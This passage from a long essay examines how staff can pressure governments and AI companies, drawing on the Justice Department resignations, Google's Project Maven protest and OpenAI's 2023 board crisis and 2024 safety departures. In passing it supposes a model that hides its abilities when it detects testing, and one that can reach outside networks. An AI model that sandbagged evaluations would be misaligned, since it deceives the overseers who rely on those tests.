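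Bush could have replaced all these officials. Gonzales had already signed in the attorney general's place, and ambitious lawyers would have wanted the vacant posts. But replacing the officials would not have undone the scandal, and senators would have asked each nominee why the last person had left. The programme's secrecy also helped the officials, because reporters would have tried to find out what had driven them out, even though they could not lawfully have described the programme. Goldsmith recalled a fear inside the department that resignations would "spark a panic" and lead to the programme's exposure.

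When staff threaten a delay to win a delay, urgency raises the cost of refusing and the cost of agreeing in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the president's choice. But urgency weakens a threat of scandal, because it makes a halt more expensive without making the scandal any worse. Suppose a walkout would cause no delay, the president thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of happening if he refuses the staff's demand, and he would pay $4 billion to avoid the scandal. Refusing then has an expected cost of $2 billion. If a month is worth $500 million to the government, a three-month halt costs $1.5 billion and he will accept it. If a close race with China makes each month worth $1 billion, the halt costs $3 billion and he will refuse.

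White House officials also appealed to urgency in 2004. Addington told Goldsmith that if he narrowed the programme he would have "the blood of 100,000 American lives on his hands". Goldsmith and Comey held out, and Bush could accept the change they wanted because it was limited, even though he believed the programme was saving lives.

### What research staff would lack

A researcher who thinks an AI model is unsafe lacks the legal standing Comey had. The executive branch normally relies on the Justice Department's view of the law, so Bush would have had to explain why he ignored his own lawyers. A safety finding is usually a judgement about risk, and a president can find another scientist who puts the risk lower.

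Comey's signature also mattered to companies outside the government. The NSA Inspector General describes an internet company that asked for a letter from the attorney general certifying that the programme was legal, and in the end stayed out because it feared lawsuits. Another company asked for a written opinion in 2003, and Ashcroft sent a letter directing it to comply. After the 11 March renewal, the NSA had to tell its partners that the president's counsel had approved the programme instead of the attorney general. An AGI project would probably depend on private companies too. If their lawyers insisted on a safety officer's signature before they supplied computing power, that officer could cause trouble for the president by refusing to sign.

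Research staff would also find it much harder to reach the president. Comey and Mueller saw Bush the morning after he renewed the programme because they were due at a briefing in his office. Gonzales and Addington had known of the legal doubts since December, yet Bush seemed not to have heard the full story. Laboratory staff would need someone who met the president regularly, such as a cabinet secretary, to carry their warning. That person would have more influence if also ready to resign. The officials who carried Szilard's petition in 1945 had no intention of resigning.

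Researchers could help such an official by supplying facts. Philbin and Goldsmith built their case partly on a mismatch between the legal opinions and what the NSA was doing, and Philbin had visited the agency several times to learn how the programme worked. On an AGI project, a president might authorise training on the understanding that a model could not reach outside networks. If an engineer knew that it could and told the government's lawyers, they would have a reason to withdraw their approval, which might affect the president more than the engineer's resignation.

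Researchers may have an advantage over both groups because they could be much harder to replace. The FAA could use supervisors and military controllers who already knew the work, and it could keep flying safe by reducing the number of flights. There might be no such substitutes for a small team that understood an unfinished model. But the FAA also had eleven years to prepare after the sick-out of 1970. Researchers who staged a brief walkout to show their strength would give the government a similar warning.

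## Google staff and Project Maven from 2018

In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract lapse, but the Pentagon found other suppliers, and Maven became one of its most widely used systems. Google later made it harder for staff to organise, and in 2025 it dropped the pledge not to develop AI for weapons that it had made in response to the protest.

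### What Google supplied

In 2017 the US military had about 1,100 drones, which recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. That April the deputy secretary of defense approved Project Maven, which would train software to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in the footage so that analysts knew where to look. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, the algorithms did not select targets or order strikes. Many people at Google still saw the work as a step towards automated killing, and they had some reason to. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the project, said that even at the beginning the team was trying to put AI on drones and perhaps on missiles.

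Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran Maven day to day, first wanted to work with Google's DeepMind laboratory but got no reply. He then turned to Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and was looking for customers. He hoped it would supply the algorithms and a kind of Google Earth for war that would show operators the results on a map.

Google won the Maven work in September 2017 through the Virginia contractor ECS Federal, an arrangement that kept Google's name hidden. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quoted an internal summary of the deal, under which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. Google's sales team expected the work to grow to $250 million a year and linked it to a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Management told staff that the Maven contract was worth $9 million.

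Google also claimed to be providing only open-source software, Gizmodo (2018) reported. If so, the military could have kept using it without Google's help, and a protest would have achieved little. But an internal timeline described a team of at least 50 people. Some of them visited a California air base to meet the analysts who would test the product, and Google's engineers kept improving it with the military. The Pentagon was therefore also buying skilled labour, which staff could withhold.

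### The protest

The first refusal was over a security feature, not Project Maven itself. Early in 2018 nine engineers in Google Cloud declined to build an "air gap", which keeps one customer's data on machines physically separate from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reported that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, listened to their objections and postponed the feature. It was not technically difficult, so he could easily have given the job to other engineers. But the nine were influential, and colleagues now knew that a refusal could work. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the boycott was a catalyst for the larger protests that followed.

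Most staff outside the cloud division first heard of Maven in February, when questions about it spread on internal message boards. Gizmodo and The Intercept made the contract public in March. In April staff sent Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, an open letter, which the Software Ethics Casebook reproduces in part. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The letter had 3,100 signatures in April, according to CNET's *Project Maven*, and nearly 4,000 by mid-May. By June it had more than 4,000, or about 5 per cent of Google's full-time staff.

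Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, defended the contract at a staff meeting and then held several debates with speakers on both sides. Managers promised an update on an ethics policy within weeks, but the policy did not appear. In May about a dozen people resigned. Many of them wrote down their reasons, which were collected in an internal document for others to read. By contrast, when Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, security officers made him hide his reason from his colleagues.

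By 1 June more than 700 academics had also signed a letter asking Google to withdraw. That day Greene told her division that Google would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that work would continue until the existing agreement ended in March 2019. On 7 June the company published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google could still sell other services to the military, but in October it withdrew from the competition for the $10 billion cloud contract. It said it could not be sure the work would fit the new principles, and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

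### Why Google gave way

Losing a dozen of its roughly 80,000 employees could not have slowed Google's work noticeably. In the formula for when a government concedes, the months of delay (*m*) were close to zero for Google. The damage to its reputation (*s*) was much larger, and its executives had worried about that damage before anyone protested. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues by email that the contract was "red meat to the media".

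The concession also cost Google little. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $137 billion in 2018, so even $250 million a year from Maven would have added less than 0.2 per cent. A longer dispute could easily have cost as much. If another 1 per cent of the staff, or 800 people, had left and replacing each had cost $300,000 (an invented figure), the total would have been $240 million. One of the people who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join Google, and the company had reason to worry about that because it competes for scarce engineers. The $10 billion contract made withdrawal more expensive, but Google might not have won it anyway, because Amazon and Microsoft already had certifications that Google lacked.

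We don't know which of these considerations decided the matter. In mid-May, Gizmodo judged that the petition and the resignations had done little to sway the executives. The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May, the day before Greene's announcement. They embarrassed her because she had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. She later wrote to staff that she had not always had accurate information.

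### Maven without Google

Google's withdrawal caused frustration and some anger in the Pentagon. "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," an official wrote in an internal memo of 28 June 2018, which the Center for Public Integrity obtained. But the Pentagon had many alternatives to Google. Before Maven began, a startup had trained a simple demonstration model on drone videos for $120,000, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event about the project in October 2017 (Fortune, 2018). After Google's announcement, more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over the work. A month after the contract became public, the Pentagon had also given Maven another $100 million.

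Google helped hand over its Maven work. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, wrote that another technology company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new company. According to Kraus, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, with a different company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work.

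After Google decided to leave, Cukor rang one of the early engineers at Palantir, a data-analysis company whose business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down. He then flew out to ask for the map-like interface he had wanted from Google. Over about six months Palantir built a pilot of what became the Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, satellite pictures and other intelligence on one screen. One member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". The protest therefore helped a company that was much keener than Google on military work.

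In 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian targets for Ukraine, and it passed on 267 of them in one day. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that Palantir had a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations around the world. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to more than $1 billion.

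Maven has grown even faster since then. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it had helped the military to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Stanley was promoting a programme he oversees, and Manson pointed out that a fast pace of strikes need not be due to AI. But the Pentagon is clearly committed to the system. In March 2026 the deputy secretary ordered officials to make it a program of record, with a regular place in the defence budget, by the end of September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports Stanley's estimate that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill,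 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

The protest may have delayed this growth. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven was not used in the strike, and a member of its team blamed Google's resistance, saying that the ten would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone feeds "had not been delayed". His claim is hard to test. Maven's first algorithms were wrong more than half the time, and Google's engineers might not have fixed them quickly either. The military also expanded Maven to more than 60 sites during 2018, the year of the protest. But Cukor had to start again on the interface with a new supplier, so a delay of some months seems plausible. It is less clear whether the delay led to more deaths. More accurate software could have spared some civilians, but faster targeting could have led commanders to order more strikes.

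### What the Pentagon and Google learned

Defence officials concluded that they had to persuade engineers who were free to refuse. Joshua Marcuse, who managed a review of military AI ethics after the protest, contrasted the United States with China, which could conscript experts. In America, he said, "They have to choose to work with us". The Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that included technology executives, to draft ethical principles for AI, and adopted a version of them in 2020. It also set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, whose first big task was search and rescue after natural disasters.

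According to the Center for Public Integrity, the dispute with Google also halted, at least for a time, officials' discussions about whether to tell military engineers more plainly that the rules allowed autonomous weapons. But Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, said the department would go ahead with less able people if it had to, even though the results would be worse.

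General Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, said the biggest lesson might be the need for transparency, FedScoop reported. He thought the Pentagon had lost Google because it had explained too little about the project. Yet soon after the protest, the Pentagon stopped answering reporters' freedom of information requests about Maven, and it keeps the programme's budget secret. Both make it harder for engineers at a future contractor to find out what they are working on.

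Google later made organising harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (interviewed in Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In 2018, open forums had let staff who would join a protest only after many others had (those with high thresholds, in Granovetter's sense) see how many colleagues were already taking part. Without those forums, an employee with doubts is more likely to think that few colleagues share them. Laura Nolan also thought that layoffs across the industry had left staff in a weaker position.

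Manson described a gentler method that many technology companies adopted. They let willing employees do government work in one part of the company while the others worked elsewhere. An objector could then avoid military work without resigning. This probably satisfied many people, but it also left the teams on military contracts with fewer people who might refuse.

In 2024 Google responded more harshly to staff who protested against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, some of whom held sit-ins at its offices. Google dismissed 50 of them, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. That was about four times the number who had resigned over Maven. The $1.2 billion contract, which Google shared with Amazon, had been running since 2021, and giving it up would have cost far more than letting Maven lapse.

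By then Google had been back in defence work for some time. In 2019 some of its staff complained to The Intercept that the company was still indirectly helping to bring advanced AI to the Pentagon and the police. It later won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract, according to The Next Web. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reported that Google's offer to the Pentagon included air-gapped systems cleared for top-secret data. The nine engineers had refused to build such a feature in 2018, and their refusal delayed it by a few years at most.

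In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, helped announce the change. Lovely quotes him as saying, "We can't take for granted anymore democratic values are going to win out." His argument was reasonable, since Russia had invaded Ukraine after Google made the pledge, and some of the 2018 signatories may have changed their minds too. But the pledge bound only Google, which could drop it without asking the staff who had won it. DeepMind's founders had obtained a similar promise when they sold the company to Google in 2014, and it did not last either.

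### Whether officials' distrust is a deterrent

In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract after the protests. Google employees had just signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a rival AI company, in a lawsuit against the Pentagon, which added to the officials' concern. Some people in the Trump administration feared that Google would pull out of an agreement again.

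So eight years later, officials still remembered a dozen resignations and a petition, but they kept buying from Google. On 10 March, Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported that Google was introducing AI agents across the Pentagon's workforce of three million and that the two were discussing classified work. In April they signed a classified contract that let the government use Google's AI for any lawful purpose. The memory of 2018 may have delayed that contract, but probably only by weeks.

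Distrust of one supplier also does little to restrain the government. An official who thinks Google's engineers might walk out can protect the programme by choosing another company, asking for stricter contract terms or keeping a second supplier ready. To deter the Pentagon from starting a project, engineers would have to convince it that staff at every capable company would refuse.

The protest had a longer influence on Google's choices. The company set up internal reviews of AI contracts after 2018, and in February 2026 it still had a review process that could stop a contract. That month it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice commands for drone swarms. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records showed that an ethics review had come first, according to Tom's Hardware. Google can apparently still turn down work that is obviously for weapons, but that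 helps less with a general-purpose model, because the company may never learn what the military uses it for.

### How far the case applies to a state project

Maven is weak evidence about a state AGI project, mainly because the protesters were pressing a company rather than a president. Google had billions of other customers and could give up a small contract without changing its business. A laboratory that exists to build AGI for the government has no other business. Google's staff also asked only that the company stop taking part, which it could do while Maven continued. Researchers who wanted to stop a dangerous training run would need the government itself to change its plans.

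Protesting at Google in 2018 was also fairly safe. The signatories' careers did not depend on security clearances, and software engineers with Google on their CVs could find well-paid work elsewhere. Most signatories did not work on Maven (more than 98 per cent, if the team had about 50 members). They could sign because news of the contract had spread through the company. On a compartmentalised project, people outside the team would not know there was anything to protest.

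The case may, however, understate what AGI researchers could achieve by refusing to work. Many companies could train software to recognise a truck in 2018, but only a handful can train the most advanced models today, so a government that lost the staff of one might struggle to replace them. Much would still depend on whether the other companies took the work. In April 2018 the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of industry employees, asked Amazon and IBM to refuse military work as well, but Amazon, which was already running some of Maven's workloads, carried on.

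## The OpenAI board crisis of 2023 and the departures of 2024

About 5 per cent of Google's staff signed the letter against Project Maven. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, 97 per cent of the staff threatened to resign in November 2023 to secure the return of Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the board had just dismissed. Within two days they got most of what they wanted. The board existed to make sure that AGI would benefit humanity, so the staff had used their leverage against a body meant to oversee the work. In 2024 several safety researchers left because they thought OpenAI was neglecting the dangers, but their departures changed much less.

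### What the board could do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money, but the non-profit's board remained "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities", as the statement announcing Altman's dismissal put it (OpenAI, 2023). Most of the directors were independent and held no shares. A majority could remove any other director without warning, and could replace the chief executive. Investors and employees had to sign an undertaking that OpenAI's founding charter "always comes first", according to Fortune (2023).

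This was a strong formal veto, because the directors could appoint a chief executive who would stop any project they thought dangerous. In practice they depended on Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion and supplied the computers. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents, reports that its first investment gave it approval rights over major decisions, including any merger or dissolution. The directors could therefore dismiss Altman on their own but could not close the company without Microsoft's consent.

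Those documents come from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused it of abandoning its non-profit purpose. The main participants testified under oath in 2025 and 2026. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case produced a great deal of evidence about November 2023, but the court did not rule on whose account was right.

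### The case against Altman

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He waited until several directors had left and most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

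Most of Sutskever's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He did not check her information with the other executives named in his memo, and said it had not occurred to him. Helen Toner, an independent director, testified that the board had no single reason for its decision. She described a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). The directors were therefore worried about whether they could supervise the company at all, and did not claim that a particular model was dangerous.

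The directors who planned to remove Altman wanted to surprise him, so they told very few people and had no way to find out how the staff would react. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He later described the process as rushed and the board as inexperienced.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. They dismissed Altman at noon the next day and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft heard only minutes before Altman did. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board. Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few colleagues. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and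 Brockman that they would resign too.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which they could register as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed an estimate that hiring OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion.

That weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and the merger could have provided managers and researchers to replace those who left. But Sutskever recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

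OpenAI's executives turned against the board. At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, they gave the directors 30 minutes to explain Altman's dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. They also argued that the company would collapse without Altman and that its collapse would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission.

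On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate his return. The directors turned him down and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, in place of Murati. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them.

The staff published their letter on Monday 20 November, telling the directors to resign and bring back Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, the staff wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join the new subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees" (text in FOX Business, *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*). Tech Monitor reported an early count of 505 signatures, and The Decoder reported 730 later that day. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI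 board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Sutskever was one of them, which left three directors holding out. A person close to the talks told the newspaper that these three were prepared to test whether the staff would actually leave. But on Tuesday they negotiated. Altman exchanged texts with Nadella and other Microsoft executives about who should join a new board, and the executives rejected some of the names. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director, stayed on with two newcomers.

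In exchange, the old board kept Altman and Brockman from regaining their board seats and got Altman to agree to an investigation by an outside law firm. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

### Why the directors gave way

Explaining the decision in court, Toner said that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the non-profit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

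People who threaten to resign together usually have to look for work separately, and some will do much worse than others. OpenAI's staff could go to one employer, with the same boss and colleagues, and expect that employer to match what they were giving up. Divided evenly among 770 people, Microsoft's $25 billion would have been about $32 million each, although actual holdings varied widely. Microsoft was acting in its own interest, because it relied on OpenAI's models for its products. Nadella also told the court that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported.

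The staff also stood to lose money if they did nothing. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was still preparing its offer on Monday, but assumed that Altman would return. Strikers normally give up income in the hope of a better deal later, but at OpenAI even an employee who cared only about money had good reason to sign.

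Each signature also gave the remaining employees a reason to sign. Shares in OpenAI would be worth little if most of the researchers left, so employees could expect to gain less by staying as the list grew. Even people with high thresholds, in Granovetter's sense, could follow the count on their phones and see it pass 500 on the first morning.

The directors had no one to replace the staff. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, said OpenAI would be "a shell of what it once was" without its leading people (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Customers were already asking rival companies about switching. The chief executive of the software company Salesforce offered to match the salary of any OpenAI researcher who sent him a CV.

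Even so, Toner's remark about destroying the company suggests that a walkout alone might not have moved her. In the formula for when a government concedes, *c* is the loss from each month of delay. A director who thought OpenAI was becoming dangerous might put that loss at zero or lower, because a company with no staff cannot build AGI. Microsoft's offer removed that option, because staff who left would have continued the same work inside an ordinary company with shareholders, where the directors would have had no say. Refusing to concede would therefore have produced neither a safer OpenAI nor a pause.

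### How many of the signatories meant it

Some of the staff were probably bluffing. A former employee who was still in touch with colleagues told Business Insider that the letter was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked" (quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*). According to Wccftech, most did not want to work for Microsoft, which they thought was slow and less generous. But they could have left OpenAI without staying at Microsoft for long, since several start-ups would have hired them, and the board would have lost them either way.

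Wccftech adds that some employees felt pressure to sign. The names were public, so once Altman's return looked likely, anyone who had not signed could expect to be identified as one of the few who had failed to support him. By Monday night, 23 employees had not signed. One of them, the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, agreed that the directors should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for the new board to be independent. He also noted that colleagues pressed people to sign. OpenAI dismissed him the following April over an alleged leak. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz connects the dismissal to his refusal to sign and suggests that a large share of those who did not sign were gone within six months. This does not prove retaliation, since people who disagreed with the letter had more reason to leave anyway.

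Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter, while others have credited it to a group of long-serving staff who had the most shares to lose.

Two of the most senior signatories, Murati and Sutskever, had assembled the case against Altman. Murati, who had supplied the screenshots, said in testimony played at the trial that Altman had been "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever said that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. In May 2026 he valued the stake he still held at about $7 billion, but he testified that he had not been worried about his shares when he signed.

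The count of 747 therefore probably overstates how many people trusted Altman. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO", but that millions of dollars were at stake. Safety staff may also have been slower to sign. An OpenAI paper on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) had nine authors still at the company, and only five of them were on the list when it had about 700 names. Nine people are too few to prove much, and some of the other four may have signed later.

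Many employees wanted Altman back for reasons beyond money. They had joined to build AGI and thought the company was doing well under him. The directors had also dismissed him without a proper explanation, so the staff had to choose between a leader they knew and a board most of them had never dealt with.

### Staff who would resist a pause

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Sam Altman, but the staff overruled them by threatening to leave. This weakens the hope that researchers would restrain a state AGI project. The threat to resign gives power to a majority of the staff, or to any group the project cannot replace, and they can use it against a safety board as easily as against a president if they want to keep building.

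A pause in training would give employees reasons to leave. The people who train the largest models would have their project stopped, and some would have nothing to do. Their shares would also fall. In an invented example, an engineer earns $300,000 a year and holds shares worth $3 million. If a year-long pause cut the company's value by 40 per cent, the engineer would lose $1.2 million, or four years' salary. A rival that was not pausing could then hire the engineer and gain valuable knowledge. Managers who expected this might decide never to pause, since they could lose their best people and speed up a competitor.

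Writers on AI safety have proposed several remedies. A company could warn staff early that a pause was possible and assign each person another job in advance, perhaps on a safety project, to begin the day training stopped. It could pay staff in cash or buy back their shares, so that they would not lose money when the company's value fell. It could also offer several years of paid leave. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause.

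The second jobs would be hard to plan because nobody can know beforehand which safety problem will cause the pause. Paid leave would work only if it was worth more than a rival's offer. Leading researchers can earn $5 million or more a year, according to Brookings' *Researchers United?*, so two years' leave for 100 of them would cost at least $1 billion. Microsoft was prepared to spend 25 times as much to keep OpenAI's staff working.

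The Brookings article, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, proposes letting staff elect a member of the company's board, or a works council that managers would have to consult. The author thinks researchers may care more than their managers about the risks, and suggests that the 2023 discussion about firing Altman might have gone differently with an elected member on the board. Such a member could have warned the other directors how employees were likely to react. But a member elected by those employees would probably have voted to keep Altman, and might also vote against a pause.

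Government scientists usually have no shares in their project, so they would lose less money from a pause than company staff would. They could still oppose a pause out of ambition, or because they feared that China would get ahead. If the government ran the project through private companies, staff with shares would still have a financial reason to oppose a pause.

If a safety board voted to halt training, a president could also copy Microsoft by setting up a new office outside the board's authority and offering every researcher a job there. Those who wanted to continue would move, leaving the board in charge of an empty laboratory. To prevent this, Congress would have to give the board power over the computers and the model files, wherever the staff worked. OpenAI's board lacked that power in 2023 because Microsoft owned the computers and held a licence to the technology.

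A safety board might still do better than the directors of 2023 if it explained its decision. Those directors gave no example of what Altman had done wrong. A board would have a stronger case if it could show the staff a failed test, such as one in which a model hid its abilities when it detected signs of testing. But on a secret project, compartmentalisation might stop the board from showing the result to most staff.

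### The resignations of 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to study how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He soon joined Anthropic. Sutskever made no such complaint, and testified that he had left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. He then founded Safe Superintelligence.

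Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Other safety researchers left that year.

The safety researchers who left in 2024 were few, departed over several months, and made no joint demand that OpenAI could have met to keep them. OpenAI also did not need their work for its next product. Losing engineers who train models delays those models, but losing safety researchers may cause no delay, and it frees their computers for other teams. A state project would have the same weakness unless its rules barred anyone from starting a training run until named safety staff had finished their tests.

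Leike, Kokotajlo and the others could still embarrass OpenAI by speaking out, but the company could use their equity to discourage them. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, reported in May 2024 that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI or admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which Piper thought was "likely worth millions of dollars" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

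OpenAI could thus use contracts to get the kind of silence that security officers had imposed on Joseph Rotblat, even though it had no state secrets to protect. People could still resign, but the agreements made it very expensive for them to explain why.

Altman apologised and said he had not known that the agreements threatened people's equity. Journalists then obtained company documents with his signature that cast doubt on his claim. OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. This was the clearest concession that followed the 2024 departures, but OpenAI gave up little by making it, because it delayed no product and ended a damaging story.

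In June 2024 current and former employees published a letter asking AI companies to protect staff who speak out about serious risks. One signatory, Jacob Hilton, credited OpenAI with changing its policy but warned that people could still fear being "fired and sued for damages". Two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, cited press reports of the insiders' warnings in a letter to Altman.

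Former staff had another chance to use their knowledge when OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the company. In April 2025 nine of them joined more than 20 other experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, Fortune reported. The version the attorneys general approved later that year left the non-profit's board formally in control, though the non-profit held only 26 per cent of the company's shares. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, since Musk and others were also fighting the plan. But the former employees could appeal to officials with the legal power to block it, an option they had never had inside the company.

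### Stay or leave

People who worry about AGI disagree about whether researchers who share their concern should work at the leading companies. The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* urged them to quit at once, arguing that the technology would end in disaster and that anyone able to build it could easily find another job. One reader, who put the chance that AI would kill everyone at over 50 per cent, replied that anyone who quit would probably be replaced by someone almost as good at the research who would "care far less" about the danger. This reader thought it better to stay until many employees could press their managers for a pause.

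Others warned of what they called "evaporative cooling", in which the people who care most leave first, as Hirschman had seen in public schools. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers would join a walkout to demand a pause. If 20 of those 30 resign over two years, and only 2 of their 20 replacements would join, the number falls to 12. Managers could ignore a walkout of 12 people much more easily.

The people who leave first may also be those who would have started the walkout. If the only person willing to act alone has already resigned quietly, the others may wait for someone else to go first, and the walkout may never start.

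However, a researcher who stays keeps contributing to work they fear. They may also change their mind as their savings and friendships come to depend on the company, or become too absorbed in the work to ask why they are there, as Feynman did at Los Alamos. A researcher waiting for the right moment to object can always find a reason to wait longer. To avoid this, someone at an AI company could follow the example of Robert Bacher's 1943 resignation letter and hand in a resignation that would take effect if, say, the company kept training a model after it had failed a safety test.

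Those who favour leaving also point to what people can do elsewhere. After the 2024 departures, some argued that former OpenAI staff could achieve more in government, which was still unsure what to do about AI, than in companies racing one another. Others replied that governments hire slowly, so there was no shame in staying until an offer came. People who leave can also start companies with different priorities, as the founders of Anthropic did. The Brookings article argues that such companies put pressure on the old ones by showing that another approach can work. But they also add to the number of firms that can build the most advanced models, so a government that lost one company's staff could turn to another.

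Whether it is better to leave or stay depends partly on the person's job. A safety researcher whose work the company ignores loses little influence by leaving, and can then warn the public unless a contract forbids it. An engineer who helps keep a large training run stable has more leverage from threatening to quit, and more reason to stay until that threat is needed. The reader who advised staying was counting on "lots of lab workers" to demand a pause together. OpenAI's staff acted together within a day in 2023, but they did it to keep the company going, and nobody has yet organised anything similar to stop a company.

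## The disputes over Pentagon AI contracts in 2026

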